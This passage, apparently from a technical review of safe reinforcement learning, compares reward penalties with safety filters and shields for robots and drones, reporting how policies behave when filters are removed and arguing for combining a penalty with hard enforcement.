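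They then ran a humanoid robot without a filter, using policies trained with both. The robot avoided obstacles even when its commands would have steered it into them, and it climbed 30-centimetre steps that made a policy trained without the method stumble. However, a policy that fails in 73 of 1,000 simulated environments offers no guarantee at any single step.

The size of the penalty matters a great deal. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew their simulated drone with its filter switched off. The mean returns below are out of a possible 250, and all are for policies trained with the filter.

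| Penalty weight | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter on, a penalty weight of 1 worked best, but a drone trained with that weight could barely follow its course once the filter was off. With a weight of 10, the drone's return was almost the same with or without the filter. Every policy still broke the limits without the filter, though less often at higher weights. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that engineers should keep the filter on even after training with a penalty.

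#### Discarding a shield after training

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) states that engineers may discard the shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy, but suggests keeping it as a monitor if that policy has no safety guarantee of its own. Discarding the shield is safe if the final policy is a table that lists one permitted action for each observation, because the table itself excludes forbidden actions. A network trained behind a mask can still choose forbidden actions once the mask is removed.

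Carr and colleagues switched off their shield after 1,000 training episodes, either at once or by applying it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The agents kept earning more reward than agents that had never had a shield, because the shield had already led them to rewards that are hard to find by chance. Gradual removal also led to far fewer violations than training without a shield, but did not prevent them all. Removing the shield gradually amounts to lowering the constraint hardness from 1 to 0 during training.

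#### Combining a penalty with hard enforcement

The main argument for using both is that safeguards can fail. Suppose a checker fails in one of every 1,000 encounters with an occupied crossing, independently of what the robot proposes. If the policy proposes go with probability 0.97, the robot enters wrongly about once in 1,030 encounters. If a penalty has reduced that probability to 0.02, the rate falls to once in 50,000.

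A penalty in the reward has no effect under a strict mask, because the robot never draws a forbidden action. The engineer can instead add a term to the network's loss:

w · (total probability that the unmasked policy gives to forbidden actions)

The software can calculate this from the scores and the mask, so the robot never has to try the action "go" at an occupied crossing to learn that it should not.

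However, a penalty can distort the task, as it did in the navigation tests of Markgraf and colleagues. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that an agent under a perfect filter can reach the best safe performance without a penalty, so adding one risks distortion for no long-run gain in reward. *Turning Safety into Competence* likewise relies on the filter itself to teach robots to avoid corrections.

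The objection is weaker when the filter might fail or an engineer might remove it. In the drone test, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 lowered the return with the filter on by 1.6 percent, well within the variation between flights, and raised the return without the filter from 31 to 211. Yang and colleagues limit the distortion by capping the part of their penalty that grows with the size of the correction, so that one very bad proposal cannot outweigh the rest of the reward.
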